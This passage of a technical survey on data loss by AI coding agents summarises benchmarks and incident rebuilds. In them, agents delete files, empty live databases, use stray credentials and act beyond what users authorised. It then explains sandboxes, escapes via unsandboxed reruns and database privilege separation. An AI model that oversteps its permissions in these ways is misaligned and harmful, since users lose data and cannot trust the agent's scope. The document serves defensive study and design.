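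No edit helped in 42 sessions, of which DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounts for 22 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. These models took the step even when the tool output just before it contained a warning. Only 14 sessions were rare slips, which suggests that the same agent would usually repeat the mistake if run again in the same situation.

An agent can also cause harm after a tool output has shown it the hazard. This happened in 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The output might be a list of files with a size of zero bytes, for example. In all 164 sessions, the agent acted without first identifying the hazard as a danger in its own text.

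### Warnings and restated rules

A second set of tests reran whole sessions with one element of the environment or prompt changed. Each model was tested only on the 7 to 11 replications where it had already done harm at least twice in three sessions. The starting rate in the table is high because of that selection, so it does not measure everyday risk.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range over the five models |
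|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Safe way of doing the task available | 67% to 100% |
| Note stating the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| Safe way named in the task | 17% to 60% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |

In the Replit rebuild, the most effective note stated that the tests drop the production database. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, harm fell to one session in 40 with this note, but only to 58% with a note that gave the bare fact without the consequence. The neutral note had the same length and position, so the improvement did not come from having extra text after the tool output.

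Restating a rule helped much less. This agrees with the case reports, where eleven warnings in capital letters did not protect SaaStr's database. A rule such as "make no changes without permission" does not identify `make test` as something to avoid. A safe test command somewhere in the project also helped little unless the task named it.

Someone has to know about a hazard before they can write a warning about it. A shop owner who knew that her tests delete live orders would give the tests a separate database instead of writing a warning. Warnings are more useful when a tool's maker knows of a danger that the user may not. For example, Prisma could have printed a warning that its comparison command was about to empty the database at the given address.

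### Tests of defences

More than half of the replications also ran with defences from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. Adding up the sessions of all five models gives these totals:

| Defence | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) |
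| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 |

How well instructions and labels worked depended on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which follow injected text more readily, accounted for 21 of the 26 failures. The row for checks on tools combines limited credentials, which reduce what the agent can do, with lists of allowed actions, which only check each request, so the total does not show how well either works alone. The defences were also tested on different replications, so the rows are not a fair comparison.

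Wang and colleagues then tried to get around the defences. Checks on an action's wording or form became less effective when the same action took another form. Tracking where data came from held up better. The researchers did not try to deceive the simulated user.

That user was unusually reliable, because it approved only what the task had asked for and never got tired or distracted. Confirmation could also interfere with the work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, against 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without, so the effect on task completion depends on how a model behaves when it has to wait.

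One experiment rebuilt an MCP tool that changed after the user had approved it. Tying approval to the tool's name allowed harm in 15 of 16 sessions. Tying it to a fingerprint of the tool's description, which the model could not see and the harness compared at each call, allowed harm in none of 16.

### Codex CLI and Claude Code

The rates so far come from a simple agent loop that Wang and colleagues wrote. To see whether real products behave differently, they ran ten of their destructive-action replications in OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both ran unattended, without approval prompts.

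Each product did harm in only 3 of 30 sessions. Both failed every time in the same case and never in the other nine. In that case, the agent had to reorganise documents stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage. Some files on the computer were only placeholders for contents that were still online. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. In the Replit case, both products asked for permission because of the code freeze. The controls lost no files.

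This result is evidence against the idea that current coding agents are generally careless with data. It does not show that the products are safer than the researchers' own loop, because in that loop the same two models did harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions. The choice of cases probably matters more than the product. About half of the ten cases concern deleted or overwritten data, and the rest include uploading private files and merging code past a failed check. They do not include the cleanup script or the deletion through links, on which GPT-5.6-luna failed every time. Three sessions per case are also too few to rule out a serious risk, since the true rate of harm could be more than half even if all three were harmless.

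The iCloud case is the most informative of the ten because the agents did check their work. The placeholder passed the user's own check because it had the right checksum, a short code used to confirm that two files match. A more careful agent that makes the usual checks would still lose the files in such a case.

### How reliable the rebuilds are

Language models did most of the finding, labelling and rebuilding of incidents, but code determined whether harm occurred. In a test, the reviewing model and the automatic checks rejected all eight faulty builds, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. Another model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records alone, and in 5 of them its rebuild and the first one differed on whether harm recurred. A rebuild therefore tests one reading of a report, and another reasonable reading might give a different result.

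In seven replications, the control may differ from the incident copy in ways other than the hazard, and five of those seven are among the 32 with statistically significant results. Wang and colleagues also caution that harm rates in a simulation with one agent loop may not reflect the risk of a product. The models might have recognised famous incidents from their training data, but three models that were given the opening of each replication named the right incident for only 12 of the 108. Those 12 led to harm about as often as the others.

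### Benchmarks of ordinary tasks

ROGUE-AI starts from incidents serious enough that someone reported them. Benchmarks instead give agents tasks that the benchmark designers wrote or adapted, and count the harmful actions agents take during those tasks.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests the agents OpenHands, smolagents, Agno and Claude Code on routine programming work, with models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-Coder-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its 7,400 test cases come from 115 real code projects and cover writing code, managing files, and running or testing functions. Eleven measures cover problems ranging from broken syntax to deleted files.

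The most striking headline rate, 98.5%, concerns agents that read the wrong files or too few, which is a different problem from lost data. Unrequested deletions were much rarer when agents only wrote code, at no more than 0.5% for every pairing of agent and model. On file tasks, the rates were far higher:

| Agent | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 24.0% | 8.0% | 17.5% |
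| OpenHands | 16.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |

These tasks ask an agent to delete a named file, find and remove one that does not belong, or move a function to another file. Removing the wrong file, or an extra one, counts as an unrequested deletion. Like the GitHub reports, the contrast with code-writing tasks suggests that the kind of work strongly affects the risk, but here the researchers know how many tasks ran.

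Do and colleagues also built a set of guidelines and special tools called Code-Kit, which cut misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands. They argue that a fix has to change the agent's tools as well as its instructions. Code-Kit changes both, so the overall figures cannot show how much each contributed.

**Overeager-Gen** uses tasks that tempt an agent to do more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder containing rubbish, project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of production passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything. The researchers score this as harm even though the task succeeded, because the user never authorised the extra deletions.

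The benchmark contains 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products and six models. The researchers included a scenario only if a scripted careful agent set off fewer of its traps than a scripted overeager agent did. This rule excludes scenarios that every agent would fail or that no agent could fail.

They also found that a benchmark can hide the behaviour it is meant to measure. In 76 paired scenarios, the prompts differed only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the agent could and could not do. Removing that paragraph raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the researchers had chosen these scenarios by hand. In the wider set, where other features also varied, the effect with GLM-4.6 fell to 2.6 percentage points, so clear permission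 boundaries help, but by an uncertain amount.

How often an agent acted beyond its authority depended more on the product than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. The researchers attribute OpenHands' low rate to the way it stops to ask before continuing. People checked 50 runs and found that the automatic scoring missed no overeager actions, but only 76% of the runs it flagged contained one, and all the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

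*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, looks harder for failures. It draws on 1,000 harmless requests and tests each agent more often on the kinds of scenario where that agent has already failed. It also adds small pressures to the prompt or files. Agents took an overeager action in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, which covered four products and five models. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

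The researchers call the 19.5% an elicitation rate, so it does not mean that one in five ordinary requests goes wrong. Their scoring also counts any added or deleted file outside the expected set, even a harmless one the user would have accepted.

OpenHands was the most cautious product in Overeager-Gen but the most overeager in SNARE, where its average rate was 36.2%, against 11.2% to 16.1% for the other three. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1% in Overeager-Gen and 42.8% in SNARE. Qu and colleagues suggest that SNARE's broader scoring and its search for weak points raised the rates. But these applied to every product, and Claude Code's rate with the same model was 8.1 points lower in SNARE. OpenHands may leave more files behind, which only SNARE's scoring would penalise, but the published totals don't show whether it does. Neither ranking is a good reason to choose one product over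 another.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) places agents in small software projects with code, configuration files and Git history. It covers 716 tasks and 13 models, and the projects run in isolated containers. Harm includes destructive changes to files, leaked data and excessive permissions. The study excludes runs in which an agent failed to do the task or refused without good reason, so a model cannot look safe by failing to do the work.

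| Danger in the task | Tasks | Runs with harm, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in project files or tool output | 289 | 70.1% |
| No attacker, but a risky shortcut | 186 | 68.3% |
| A warning somewhere in the project | 241 | 82.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of harm at 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest at 84.7%. A more capable model is not always safer. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to do the task less often than DeepSeek-V3 but did harm more often (79.6% vs. 72.4%). One likely reason is that an agent that gets further in a task has more chances to do damage.

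Agents did worst on SABER's warning tasks, although warnings helped a lot in ROGUE-AI. The difference is where the warnings appear. SABER puts them in places such as a README, a code comment or a configuration file, so the agent has to find them and work out that they apply. The successful note in ROGUE-AI came after every tool output and stated exactly what would happen. Together, the results suggest that documentation alone is a poor safeguard, at least for the models tested.

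### Why the rates differ

| Study | Share of runs with harm or an overeager action | What raises or lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI, main runs | 18% to 33% by model | Rebuilds of known incidents |
| ROGUE-AI, two products | 10% each | Ten cases, one of which always failed |
| SWE-Misbehavior, unrequested deletions | 8% to 24% on file tasks | Tasks already involve moving or deleting files |
| Overeager-Gen | 0.2% to 27.7% by product and shared model | Some scenarios omit the limits of permission |
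| SNARE | 4.8% to 57.2% by product and model | Search for weak points, broad scoring |
| SABER | 54.7% to 84.7% by model | Every task contains a danger; failed runs excluded |

These failure rates don't measure the chance that an agent will destroy data in a normal working day, because each study's design determines how often the agent meets a danger. In SABER, it meets one every time. If a user's projects contained such a danger in one session in 1,000 and an agent failed 60% of the time, it would cause harm in 0.06% of sessions. Experiments estimate the 60% but provide little evidence of how common the dangers are.

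SNARE and ROGUE-AI both estimate how much the model matters, but their percentages are not directly comparable because they include different sources of variation. In SNARE, the product (the software around the model) explains 56% of the variation, the model explains 21%, and particular combinations of the two explain the remaining 23%. In ROGUE-AI, the model explains 2%. SNARE compares the average rates of 20 pairings, which leaves out differences between tasks. ROGUE-AI includes the enormous differences between its 108 replications, which leave a smaller share for everything else.

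Hu and colleagues found that changing the harness had little effect. Across three agent loops on the same 100 tasks, the average harm rate was 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0%, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Those loops all used the same isolated projects and scoring, whereas the products in SNARE come with their own instructions, tools and habits of asking the user. Plausibly, the bare loop matters little and what a maker adds to it matters a lot, although no study here tests that directly.

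### Varying deletion and code execution separately

In all of these experiments, the coding agents have a shell or another way to run code. To show that deletion and code execution are more dangerous together than apart, an experiment would have to switch each ability on and off separately and compare how much data is lost. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest experiment varies an agent's tools but measures cost and success rather than security. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex CLI with three sets of tools: the default tools, a shell plus tools for reading but not editing files, and only a tool for running code. The agents worked on 100 software repair tasks and a separate set of computations.

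Success rates differed by less than three percentage points between the sets of tools. Using only code execution was 24.6% cheaper than the best alternative for Claude Code's computations and 19.9% cheaper for Codex CLI's repairs. It was 14.4% more expensive for Claude Code's repairs, but that difference could be chance. Taking the dedicated tools away barely limited the agents, which supports the argument about overlapping abilities. The result gives no evidence on safety, because the researchers switched off the approval prompts and sandboxes and did not count harm. They also did not test an agent without code execution.

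*Aletheia* (2026) removes one permission at a time from a coding agent, restoring each before removing the next, and checks whether the agent can still finish its task. It treats a permission the task does not need as a reason for suspicion. However, if two tools can do the same job, the task succeeds when either one is removed, so the test marks both as unnecessary even though removing both may make the task impossible. Similarly, if an experiment removed only the deletion tool from an agent with a shell, the agent could still delete data through the shell. Researchers might then find no change in harm and wrongly conclude that deletion was not the problem.

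A direct test would need at least four versions of the same agent. In the web shop, these would have neither ability, only `delete_rows`, only Python with the database password, or both. The extra harm from combining the abilities would be

harm with both − harm with deletion only − harm with code only + harm with neither

With invented rates of 20%, 5%, 10% and 1%, the combined effect is 6 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate effects. The test should also include an approval prompt on `delete_rows`, with and without the password available to Python. If the argument about unguarded routes is right, the prompt should prevent far more losses when Python lacks the password.

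Such a test would not be expensive. Telling a 20% harm rate from a 10% one takes about 200 sessions per version. Wang and colleagues spent at most $47 per model on their main runs, which averaged almost 1,300 sessions a model. Matched controls like theirs would also show whether the harm came from the tools or the task.

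## Sandboxes: how they work and which losses they prevent

In the formula for expected loss, a sandbox reduces the amount of data within reach of a wrong action.

To delete a file or open a network connection, a program sends a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally checks mainly whether the user's account has permission. A sandbox makes the kernel apply further limits, or runs the program in an environment where the file or connection does not exist.

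### What each design shares with the computer

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host (the computer they run on) a sandboxed program still uses. A program that shares more of the host usually starts faster and needs less setup, but a bug in any shared part could let it escape the sandbox.

**Process sandboxes** share the most with the host. The command runs on the host's kernel and usually sees the host's files. On a Mac, the harness generates a profile for the built-in tool, Seatbelt. The profile lists rules about files, connections and system calls, and macOS enforces them on the command and everything it starts. On Linux, Bubblewrap builds a private view of the file system, and the harness chooses which host folders appear in it and which of them the command can change. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, works without a private view. It lets a program give up its own rights to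 certain folders before it starts the command. Codex and Cursor also use seccomp, which blocks selected system calls.

In Claude Code's process sandbox, for example, commands can connect to the outside only through a proxy, according to Anthropic's documentation. The proxy is a program that runs outside the sandbox and passes on connections to approved host names. `curl`, `npm` and Git over HTTPS use the proxy. Most database drivers ignore it, so they can't connect even to an approved host.

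A process sandbox adds little delay because no second operating system has to start. The main drawback is that some programs stop working. Docker fails inside Claude Code's sandbox. On a Mac, Terraform and the GitHub and Google Cloud command-line programs may be unable to verify secure connections.

**Containers**, such as Docker's, also use the host's kernel, but each has its own file system, tools and libraries. A program in a container can access a host folder only if someone has mounted it, or made it available inside the container. The container also has its own network connection, which its owner can switch off or filter. For example, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sample container for Codex with a firewall that allows only listed addresses.

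The user has to reinstall the project's tools inside a container, and on a Mac a container runs only Linux programs. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, gives this as the reason Cursor rejected containers on macOS. Cursor also rejected virtual machines there because of their startup delay and memory use, and chose Seatbelt, which Apple deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses. Haugland says the slowest part of Cursor's Linux sandbox is finding and replacing the files that the user has told Cursor to hide, but gives no timings.

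**User-space kernels** are ordinary programs that do much of a kernel's work, adding a layer between a sandboxed program and the host. The best-known example, gVisor, answers most of a container's system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. The container's owner restricts its access to files and the network much as for any other container. gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, such as those that open thousands of small files, and programs that need a Linux feature it lacks don't run.

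When Claude writes code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Anthropic runs it in gVisor containers on its own servers and discards the files after each session. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the damage an agent could do in this setup as minimal. The isolation also makes the agent less useful, because it can't reach the files on a user's laptop to repair a program there.

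**Small virtual machines** each have their own kernel. They share only a few emulated devices and the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical computer between them. Amazon Web Services built Firecracker to run many customers' short programs side by side. It leaves out most of the devices that a full virtual machine emulates, which cuts startup time and memory use. Files arrive on a virtual disk and network traffic passes through a virtual network card, so the host can filter both from outside. The computer still has to start a separate operating system for each virtual machine and keep it in memory.

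Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, uses a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chooses which folder the agent can access. Anthropic also offers a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. That would stop an accidental `rm`, although an agent with write access can still overwrite a file with useless content.

This strong isolation had side effects. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside it and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

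**WebAssembly runtimes** run programs compiled to WebAssembly, a format originally designed for running programs inside a web browser. These programs can't make system calls and can use only the functions that the runtime provides. The runtime can give a program access to one folder and no network, which resembles the capabilities Hardy proposed after the loss of the billing file. WebAssembly programs start quickly but often run somewhat slower than ordinary ones. Compatibility is poor because programs must be compiled specially for the format, so a WebAssembly runtime suits a short calculation that the model wrote better than a web shop's test suite.

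Anthropic has reported flaws in the sandboxes and similar protections of its own products, and Pirch and colleagues found flaws in those of the assistants they tested. Outsiders also find these protections hard to judge. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, but praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

### Defaults in the main coding agents

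Besides Codex and Cursor, whose sandboxes were on by default, Zhong and colleagues compared four other harnesses. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot left it to the user to switch a sandbox on, and OpenCode had none. Gemini CLI used Docker containers and the others used process sandboxes. The makers' current documentation, together with that of the code editor Zed, gives these defaults:

| Harness | On by default | Where shell commands can write | Network |
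|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Project and temporary folders, except `.git` | Off |
| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | Project and temporary folders, except some settings files | Cursor's list of common sites |
| Zed | Yes | Project folders, except `.git` | Off |
| Claude Code | No | Working folder and a temporary folder, except some settings files | Each new site needs approval |
| GitHub Copilot | No, in the Copilot app | Depends on the configuration | Open |

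Sandbox designs have changed more than their default settings. Codex now uses Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, whereas Zhong and colleagues recorded it using Landlock. In June, GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of local sandboxes for Copilot on macOS, Linux and Windows, built on Microsoft's MXC technology. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* notes that they stay off in the Copilot app unless a company's administrators require them. The network setting is the weakest of the five because the Copilot sandbox allows outgoing connections by default, as VS Code's documentation confirms.

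Sandbox support on Windows varies by tool. Codex has a sandbox that runs directly on Windows. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows, and switching it on without WSL2 gives no protection. Cursor and Zed also depend on WSL2. The developer who lost 48,218 files through junctions was using Claude Code on a Windows computer.

A sandbox can also be missing without the user noticing. If a component the sandbox needs isn't installed, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. A setting makes it refuse to start instead.

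Protecting the `.git` folder is very important for recovering deleted files. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, so a sandboxed command that deletes every source file leaves the committed versions intact. This also prevents an agent from committing its own work from inside the sandbox, since a commit writes to that folder. Claude Code protects only a few files there, such as the repository's settings, and leaves the stored history writable. For folders without version control, Codex recommends read-only access.

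Claude Code's sandbox also blocks writes to the files that hold its own permission rules, which closes a gap described among the threat models.

Most of these limits apply to writing. Claude Code's default lets sandboxed commands read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. Cursor's *Run Modes* gives the same default, and since 1 October 2026 users have been able to confine reads to the project folder. An agent that finds a credential can use it to destroy data on other computers, a risk few developers will associate with read access.

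### Rerunning a failed command outside the sandbox

Software projects use resources outside their own folders. A build may write to a shared cache, and a test may need a database. Zhong and colleagues explain that sandboxes handle unexpected needs badly because Docker and Bubblewrap fix the visible folders when the sandbox starts. Similarly, a program under Landlock can tighten its limits but never loosen them. A command that needs an unlisted folder fails, and the sandbox cannot pause it while the user decides whether to allow access.

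Network access is easier to adjust. Claude Code's proxy keeps running alongside the command, so it can hold a connection to an unknown host until the user allows or denies it.

For everything else, the usual solution is to run the command again. In Claude Code this happens in four steps:

1. The sandboxed command fails, and the harness returns the error to the model. If the sandbox blocked a connection, the error names the host.
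2. The model may call the shell tool again with an option that turns the sandbox off for this one command.
3. In the ordinary mode, the user sees an approval prompt with the title "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In auto mode, a second model decides. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs at once.
4. The command runs with all of the user's rights.

The last step gives the command far more access than it needs. A build that needed one more folder can now write to any folder the user can. Claude Code can also add a single folder or host to those the sandbox allows, and Anthropic recommends this over running a tool outside the sandbox.

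The prompt in the third step shows the command, so it has the same weakness as other approval prompts. `npm test` looks as harmless outside the sandbox as inside it. A standing permission for a command also covers rerunning it outside the sandbox, so a user who has allowed every `curl` command won't see a prompt when one is rerun there.

Codex likewise asks before it leaves the sandbox, and users can hand those requests to a reviewing agent. In Cursor's recommended mode, a small model reviews reruns, and Cursor warns that the model can allow something the user would have blocked. According to Haugland, the agent in early versions of Cursor kept repeating a failed command without asking for more access. Cursor then added the limit responsible to the error messages and, in some cases, a recommendation to ask for wider permissions. This improved the agent's results in Cursor's own tests, but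 it also means that the harness sometimes prompts the agent to ask to leave the sandbox.

Users can prevent the rerun outside the sandbox by turning on Claude Code's strict mode, which ignores the option that disables the sandbox. An administrator can impose strict mode on a whole company. Commands listed as exceptions still run outside the sandbox. In the mode that skips permission prompts, users also have to switch on the strict list of hosts, because the proxy otherwise allows nearly any connection.

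Strict settings are safest for people who can give the agent everything it needs in advance. Others will run into repeated failures, and a sandbox poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine avoids many of these failures because the agent can install tools and change files freely inside it. This also covers the built-in file tools and local MCP servers, provided they run inside it.

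### Three losses inside a typical sandbox

Suppose a sandbox lets commands write only to the project and temporary folders, read the whole computer, and connect only to approved hosts. The user has switched off reruns. Three kinds of loss then turn out very differently:

| Loss | Limit on file writes | Limit on the network | Credential removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted home directory | Saves everything outside the project | No effect | No effect |
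| Cloud volume deleted with a stored token | No effect | Prevents it if the provider's address is blocked | Prevents it |
| Tests that reset the live database | No effect on a remote database | Prevents it, but the tests cannot run | Prevents it, and the tests can use a separate database |

In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell reads an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. Inside the sandbox, the kernel would have blocked the deletion of personal files and settings outside the project folder, whether the agent used a shell command or Python.

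The project itself is less safe. Programmers usually keep their projects somewhere in the home directory, and a recursive `rm` continues after a refusal, so it can delete the project's files when it reaches them. Codex's protection of `.git` would let the programmer restore whatever she had committed, but with Claude Code's she might need a copy on another computer. Claude Code sends `rm` commands through its ordinary permission checks when it recognises a critical folder as the target, even if the user has allowed sandboxed commands to run without prompts.

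The sandbox also depends on where the user starts the agent. If she starts it in her home directory, that directory becomes the project, and nearly all her files are in the writable area.

At PocketOS, the agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a request that deleted a cloud volume on Railway's servers. No file on the programmer's computer changed, so a limit on writing files would not have prevented the loss. A limit on reading files would have helped only if the file containing the token was outside the project.

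A network rule could have stopped the request. Codex blocks all connections by default, and Claude Code's sandbox would have prompted the user to approve Railway's address the first time. Under Cursor's current defaults, Railway isn't on the list of approved sites, so Cursor's reviewing model would decide whether to allow the request.

But an agent working on a Railway project may need Railway's address, for example to check whether a new version has started. Once the user approves the address, the rule allows deletions as well as that check. Claude Code's proxy normally sees only the host name, because the connection is encrypted. By default, Cursor allows every address ending in `googleapis.com`, which Google Cloud uses for its services, so a sandboxed command with the right credential could delete storage there without a prompt.

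The same difficulty applies to Grigorev's loss at DataTalks.Club. Terraform must connect to AWS to manage anything there, and `terraform destroy` uses the same connection as `terraform plan`. When Terraform has connection errors on a Mac, Anthropic suggests running it outside the sandbox, where it has the user's stored credentials.

Removing the credential works even when the address is open, because the request relied on the ambient authority that the credential gave it. Claude Code can hide chosen files and environment variables from sandboxed commands, but it has no built-in list, so the user has to name each one. A user may list the main password file but forget an old token that the agent later finds. Blocking all reads outside the project is safer because the user doesn't have to remember each file.

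Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder instead of a real credential and have the proxy insert the real one in requests to approved hosts. This keeps the command from leaking the credential, but a request to delete a volume would still succeed if Railway were an approved host.

In the web shop, `npm test` empties whichever database the configuration file names, which here is the live one. If that database runs on another server, Claude Code's sandbox would save the orders by accident, because the shop's database driver would ignore the proxy and fail to connect. The tests would then fail, as they would in Codex, which has no network access.

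The programmer still needs to know whether the repair works, so she may approve a rerun outside the sandbox or list `npm test` as a permanent exception. The tests then empty the live database as before. Anthropic's documentation suggests an exception for a database client that can't connect, with an approval prompt before each run. That prompt would help only if the programmer knew which database the tests use.

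A container with a firewall can be more precise, because its owner can allow the address of a test database and block the address of the live one. This doesn't work in the case Wang and colleagues rebuilt, where the tests and the live site share a single database, so any rule that lets the tests run also lets them delete the live records.

Removing the live database's password from the sandbox prevents the loss even if the agent has network access. The tests then need a second database and a password that opens nothing else. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex provides part of this protection by default. Before the agent starts work, it removes the secrets the user has configured, and it keeps the agent offline.

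Small programs often keep their data in a single file, for example with SQLite, a database that needs no server or password. If that file is in the project folder, tests the agent runs can empty it without a credential or a network connection, and a sandbox that lets the agent edit the project won't prevent this. The owner has to keep the live file outside that folder or have a copy that the agent can't change.

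### What the vendors have measured

Vendors' published figures measure interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

These are the companies' own figures, and both companies want people to use their agents with fewer interruptions. Neither company gives the number of sessions or shows that the sandboxed and unsandboxed agents did similar work. The percentages also don't show that Anthropic's sandbox works better than Cursor's, because they measure different things, and an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt.

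A sandbox mostly removes permission prompts for commands that it confines. It protects everything outside its boundary, but the agent can delete uncommitted work inside it without asking. Losing the prompts increases that risk only if people were using them to catch mistakes, and users approved about 93% of them, according to Anthropic's usage data. Some of the refusals may have been valuable, but the data don't show how many of the refused commands would have caused harm.

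If the same 93% approval rate applies to requests to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, commands that the sandbox blocks will often run anyway. The rate for reruns could be much lower, since these prompts are rarer and say which protection will be missing. Vendors could settle this by publishing how often users approve reruns and how often they later undo what those commands did.

Haugland also reports that in February 2026, a third of requests used the sandbox on systems where Cursor supported it. Three months later, Cursor made its current mode the recommended default.

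## Privilege separation: keeping destructive rights away from generated code

A sandbox doesn't protect the web shop's orders if it can connect to the live database and holds the owner's password, because a Python program inside it can still drop every table. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an ordinary key can't be tied to one task or to a fixed period.

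The remedy is an old security rule called least privilege, under which every person and program holds only the rights that the current task needs. Privilege separation applies the rule inside a single system. Fokou's model is OpenSSH, a standard program for logging in to other computers. The code that handles network data is the most likely to be attacked, so OpenSSH runs it in a process with few rights. That process has to ask a small privileged process to perform the few operations that need more. An attacker who takes over the network process doesn't gain the rights of the privileged one.

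Agents that run on a user's own computer often lack privilege separation. The source code audit *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that in programs like OpenClaw, every component from the prompt builder to the permission check runs with the same rights, so a fault in one can affect the others.

### A database with three roles

PostgreSQL, a database system, lets an owner create roles, which are accounts with their own passwords and permissions. Suppose the shop's tables belong to the role `shop_owner`, and the programmer adds two roles for her agent. Programs written by the model log in as `code_reader`. A dedicated deletion tool, which the harness runs outside the sandbox, logs in as `order_marker`. This tool records the time in a column called `deleted_at` and leaves the row in place, and the website hides every order that has a time there.

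Logged in as `shop_owner`, which in this example may also create roles, she runs:

```sql
CREATE ROLE code_reader  LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
CREATE ROLE order_marker LOGIN PASSWORD '...';

ALTER TABLE public.orders ADD COLUMN deleted_at timestamptz;
GRANT SELECT ON public.orders TO code_reader;

CREATE PROCEDURE public.mark_deleted(target bigint)
LANGUAGE sql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
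AS $$
  UPDATE public.orders SET deleted_at = now()
  WHERE id = target AND deleted_at IS NULL;
$$;

REVOKE EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE public.mark_deleted(bigint) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE public.mark_deleted(bigint) TO order_marker;
```

`GRANT SELECT` lets `code_reader` read the table and nothing more. `mark_deleted` is a stored procedure, a small program kept in the database. `SECURITY DEFINER` makes it run with the rights of the role that created it, so `order_marker` can mark an order without any rights to the table itself. The `search_path` line prevents a caller from substituting its own functions for the ones the procedure uses. PostgreSQL lets every role call a new procedure by default, so without the `REVOKE` line, `code_reader` could call `mark_deleted` too.

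| Statement | `code_reader` | `order_marker` | `shop_owner` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM orders` | Works | Fails | Works |
| `UPDATE orders SET total = 0` | Fails | Fails | Works |
| `DELETE FROM orders` | Fails | Fails | Works |
| `TRUNCATE orders` | Fails | Fails | Works |
| `DROP TABLE orders` | Fails | Fails | Works |
| `CALL mark_deleted(1041)` | Fails | Works | Works |

The four-line Python program from the threat model now finds only the password for `code_reader`, so its `DELETE` statement fails with a "permission denied" error. The error is the same however the statement is worded and whichever program sends it.

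Privilege separation works only if the passwords are stored in different places. The environment where generated code runs can contain the `code_reader` password. The harness has to keep the `order_marker` password where generated code can't read it, and the agent should never have access to the `shop_owner` password. If all three are in the project's `.env` file, generated code can use any of them.

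A program running as `code_reader` can still read every customer's order and, if the sandbox has network access, send the data elsewhere. It can also slow the shop down with heavy queries. Withholding write rights is safer than relying on PostgreSQL's setting that makes a role's sessions read-only by default, because a program can turn that setting off with one statement but can't give itself a right the owner never granted.

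As `order_marker`, the agent could hide all 20,000 orders by calling the procedure 20,000 times. The shop would appear to have no orders, and nobody would pack any parcels until someone noticed. But the rows would still be in the table, and `shop_owner` could restore them with one statement that clears every mark made since the mistake began. The programmer could also add a limit to the procedure, such as 20 orders a day, which would apply to every program that calls it.

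The tests now fail as well. If `npm test` logs in to the live database as `code_reader`, it stops when it tries to empty the first table. The orders survive, but the programmer doesn't know whether the repair works. The agent also can't add a column, because only the table's owner can change its structure. To test its changes, the agent needs a separate database that it is allowed to destroy.

### Separate environments and database branches

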